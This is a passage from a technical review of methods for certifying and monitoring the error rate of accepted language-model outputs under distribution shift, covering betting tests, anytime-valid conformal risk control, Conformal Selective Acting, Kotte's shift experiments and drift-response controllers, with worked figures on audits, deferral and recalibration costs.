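| 2% | Certified | 190 | 1,900 | 38 |
| 4% | Certified | 2,040 | 20,400 | 820 |
| 9.2% | Alarm | 155 | 1,550 | 142 |
| 15% | Alarm | 33 | 330 | 50 |
| 30% | Alarm | 7 | 70 | 21 |

Large problems show up quickly, but certifying an error rate close to the target takes thousands of audits. To avoid releasing uncertified outputs, an operator can defer everything at first and have reviewers label the outputs the system would have accepted.

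Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro run a betting test for each candidate threshold, but their guarantee covers the overall error rate, which is easier to certify than the error rate among accepted outputs because deferred outputs count as zero loss. At a 40% acceptance rate and a 10% audit rate, certification takes about 460 inputs and about 18 audits if no audit finds an error. When Khosravi and Huo adapted the method to a simulated stream with a 10% target, the overall error rate was 4.2%, but 14.7% of accepted outputs were wrong.

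### Recalibrating as labels accumulate

An operator who adds new labels to the calibration set may want to recompute the threshold each time. But the high-probability guarantees described earlier cover only one calibration set of a fixed size. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) shows that, under mild conditions, the risk at thresholds computed with those fixed-size margins will exceed the target infinitely often as the set keeps growing.

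Hultberg and colleagues replace the usual margin with a larger one, so that with probability at least 1 − δ the overall risk is within the target at every size of the calibration set. With a 5% target and δ at 10%, their formula gives no usable threshold before 111 cases, compared with 19 for ordinary conformal risk control. In the worked example with 999 cases, the system could accept 26 wrong calibration outputs, compared with 49 under the ordinary rule and 40 under the high-probability rule for a single calibration. The margin shrinks from 2.4 percentage points at 999 cases to 0.8 points at 9,999. They prove that no margin that shrinks at a faster rate can keep this guarantee.

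The guarantee holds only if all cases are drawn independently from one distribution, or if the operator knows the exact weights that correct for a shift. If a price change makes old answers wrong, the growing set of labels still includes those from before the change, which can hide the new errors.

### What a shift does to a certificate

A certificate from a betting test is evidence about the outputs the operator has already audited. Suppose a threshold passes after 45 audits without an error, and a new policy then makes 15% of accepted outputs wrong. The test result was correct, because the threshold was safe when it passed, but the certificate is no longer useful evidence about the current error rate.

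Tracking the same wealth after certification is a slow way to detect a rise in the error rate. With κ at 0.5 and a 2% error rate, 1,000 audits typically raise the wealth to about 80,000. If the error rate then jumps to 15%, the wealth takes about 120 more audits to fall below 10, and in that time the system releases about 1,200 outputs, 180 of them wrong. A new alarm test started at the time of the change would need about 33 audits to raise an alarm. However, alarm tests lose wealth while the system performs well, so the operator has to restart them regularly, and each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

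### Conformal Selective Acting

Khosravi and Huo designed Conformal Selective Acting for models that keep learning during deployment, like the clinical question-answering model in their hospital example. It runs a betting test on each of 15 candidate thresholds and uses the loosest one certified so far. It defers every output until a threshold is certified. A verifier, such as a rule that checks drug doses, tests every output automatically, including the deferred ones. Audits are unnecessary if the verifier catches the errors that matter, but the guarantee covers only errors it can detect.

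With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the error rate among released outputs stays within α plus a slack at all times. The slack shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of released outputs, but it can be large early on. In one experiment with a 40% target, the running error rate reached 57.7% after the first 500 released outputs. Khosravi and Huo did not count this as a violation because the excess was within the slack.

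The method does not require exchangeable cases, but it assumes that the model and score change only between outputs and that a looser threshold never has a lower accepted error rate. Its most important assumption is that the loosest safe threshold never becomes stricter. The method therefore does not cover the shifts that worry operators most, in which a previously safe threshold becomes unsafe.

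For such shifts, Khosravi and Huo propose discarding all certificates at preset times and starting again. They recommend restarting every 1,000 to 2,000 outputs under moderate shift and estimate that recertification takes 100 to 400 outputs. That estimate may be realistic for loose targets, but not for a 5% one. Their formula sets the bet from the average result so far, and at a 5% target the bet never exceeds about 0.055 while the outputs are error-free. With δ at 10%, certifying a threshold then takes more than 2,000 verified outputs without an error, compared with fewer than 100 at a 20% target. A system that restarted as often as they recommend would therefore release almost nothing at a 5% target. Khosravi and Huo prove that the time to certify grows at the best possible rate as the accepted error rate approaches the target, but this does not rule out a large constant factor.

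The experiments show the same dependence on the target. The method had no violations in 480 simulated streams across eight question sets from medicine, law, finance, science and mathematics. Each stream repeated its test questions 30 times in shuffled order. At a 5% target, however, the method released outputs on only one set, school mathematics, where the model's base error rate was already 5%.

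Khosravi and Huo also tested 16 combinations of target and question order, most of them with difficulty that changed over time. The method had no violations in 160 streams but deferred everything in 9 of the 16 combinations. Learn then Test, calibrated once, had violations in 4 combinations. Adaptive conformal inference had violations in 15, though it was not designed to keep the accepted error rate within the target at every moment.

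In five further experiments, the model was fine-tuned between batches of questions. The method had no violations in 100 streams and accepted more than half the outputs, with targets between 15% and 40%. On a Spanish health licensing exam, it accepted 91% of answers at a 30% target, and 27.2% of the accepted answers were wrong. The model's base error rate was 28.5%, so the threshold removed few errors. At targets of 20% and 25%, the method deferred every answer.

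If verifying every output is too expensive, the operator can check a random sample and weight the results. In a mathematics test, the first certificate took about 705 outputs when the verifier checked 10% of them, compared with 70 when it checked all of them. Runs with violations rose from 1 in 20 to 6 in 20. This exceeds the guarantee's average limit of 4 in 20, but 20 runs are too few to show that the method failed.

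### Kotte's shift experiments

Kotte tested both gradual and abrupt shifts. For gradual drift, Kotte kept each dataset in its original order, such as publication order for news articles, then calibrated on the first 60% and tested on the last 40%. A fixed threshold missed its target in 15 of 25 configurations. When Kotte added copies of high-loss cases to simulate falling quality, the share of misses rose from 8% to 56%. These figures come from a run before Kotte corrected parts of the calibration procedure, so they are weaker evidence than the later results.

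To test abrupt shifts, Kotte calibrated on one dataset and tested on another, with a target of at most 10% error among accepted outputs. Twelve of the 16 transfers involved extracting names and went from news articles to social media posts or Wikipedia text. The other four went from trivia questions to questions people had typed into Google. The fixed threshold missed the target in 14 transfers, and in the other two the system accepted almost nothing. Average losses on the new datasets ranged from 40% to 84%, so any method would have had to defer at least a third of the outputs to meet the target.

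Kotte also reports that adaptive conformal inference reduced the misses under gradual drift from 15 of 25 to 1 of 25, but failed on 14 of the 16 transfers. Neither result is reliable, because the printed update appears to have the wrong sign. Kotte's system accepts outputs with scores at or above λ, but the update adds γ(α − loss) to λ, so an accepted error lowers the threshold and makes the system accept more outputs. The same sign appears in the main text, the pseudocode and the accompanying theorem.

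The transfer results are consistent with this mistake. In one transfer from news to social media, the system accepted 99% of outputs with an average loss of 53%. Across all the transfers, increasing the step size reduced average deferral from 59% to 26%, although the losses were far above the target. The correct rule should defer more when losses are that high. The runs therefore don't show how well adaptive conformal inference handles abrupt shifts. The results for the fixed threshold don't depend on the update.

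Kotte's alternative is a monitor that receives a label for every output, whether accepted or deferred. For each threshold, it maintains an upper bound on the average loss so far, then uses the loosest threshold whose bound is within the target. It had no misses in the 16 transfers, but only because it deferred everything. It was more useful where the target was easier to reach. On structured records, without a shift, it released 65% of one model's outputs with no errors at a 10% target. With a 40% target, it released 56% of outputs in one of the transfers to social media and stayed within the target.

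Kotte argues that full feedback is necessary because, under arbitrary shift, a method that sees labels only for accepted outputs cannot guarantee the accepted error rate at every moment. An adversary can make the first accepted output wrong, which puts the accepted error rate at 100%, and a method can avoid this only by never accepting anything.

The conclusion is correct, but the proof does not depend on the missing labels. The same adversary can defeat the full-feedback monitor by making the model right while the system defers everything and wrong on the first output the system accepts. A guarantee therefore needs a limit on the shift, such as Khosravi and Huo's assumption that safe thresholds stay safe.

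If a system gets labels only for accepted outputs, it can't test whether a looser threshold would be safe, and it stops getting labels once it defers everything. Human review provides labels for deferred outputs, and audits can provide them for accepted ones.

### Alarm, full deferral or fresh calibration

An alarm does not change what the system releases, so the operator has to decide in advance how to respond to one. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) automates the response. Its controller labels a random sample of recent cases and calculates an upper bound on the recent error rate. If the bound is above the target, the system hands cases to people and the controller moves on to stronger measures, such as retraining the model or restoring an earlier version. The controller requests more labels when unlabelled data suggest a shift and fewer when conditions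 look stable.

Lamaakal and colleagues report almost no safety violations, at moderate cost, on two image datasets and a synthetic stream, but they did not test language models. Their bound requires random sampling within the recent window but assumes almost nothing about the shift. Because the bound describes past cases, it cannot rule out a change in the next one.

The easiest response to a weak signal of drift is to audit more accepted outputs. The unlabelled drift tests that Saeed and colleagues tried can trigger this increase. In the example where hard inputs became riskier, raising the audit rate from 10% to 50% would trigger an alarm after about 310 accepted outputs instead of about 1,550. It would still take about 155 audits, but the system would release about 28 errors before the alarm instead of 142.

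Full deferral stops the errors immediately, assuming reviewers correct them all. In the same example, it adds 720 reviews for every 1,000 inputs and prevents 66 errors, or about 11 reviews per error prevented. This is worthwhile for medication lists but perhaps not for routine support tickets. It also requires enough reviewers to handle more than three times the usual 280 reviews.

These reviews can also provide the fresh calibration set, because reviewers label outputs at every score while the system defers everything. The operator can use the first 999 cases after the switch to set a new threshold, as long as reviewers judge each case before seeing the model's answer. The operator should fix the starting point by a rule, such as the first case after the alarm, because choosing it after looking at the errors could bias the sample in either direction. If the labels show that the base error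 rate has risen, the operator can check the minimum deferral before looking for a new threshold.

An operator without enough reviewers to check every output can keep the old threshold while collecting labels. For every 1,000 inputs, reviewers label the 280 deferred outputs and auditors check about 72 of the 720 accepted ones. With these 352 labels, the estimated overall error rate at the old threshold has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, compared with 0.8 if people check all 1,000. Matching that precision takes about ten times as many inputs, and the system keeps releasing errors in the meantime.

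Operators don't need an alarm to detect changes they plan themselves. Before switching to a new model or prompt, they can run it on current inputs without releasing its outputs, label the results and calibrate on them.

Each recalibration also adds another chance of choosing an unsafe threshold. If an operator recalibrates every month with δ at 10%, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one unsafe threshold in a year can be as high as 72%. To keep the yearly chance at 10%, the operator would need to set δ to about 0.8% each month. For a 5% target, the minimum number of accepted cases without an error then rises from 45 to 94.

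Recalibrating helps only if the data distribution stays stable for longer than it takes to collect the labels. A team that labels 100 cases a day needs ten days to collect 999. If prices or policies change every week, the new threshold is out of date before it is used. The team could calibrate on fewer cases with a wider margin, which sends more outputs to reviewers, or it could keep deferring the types of input that change fastest.
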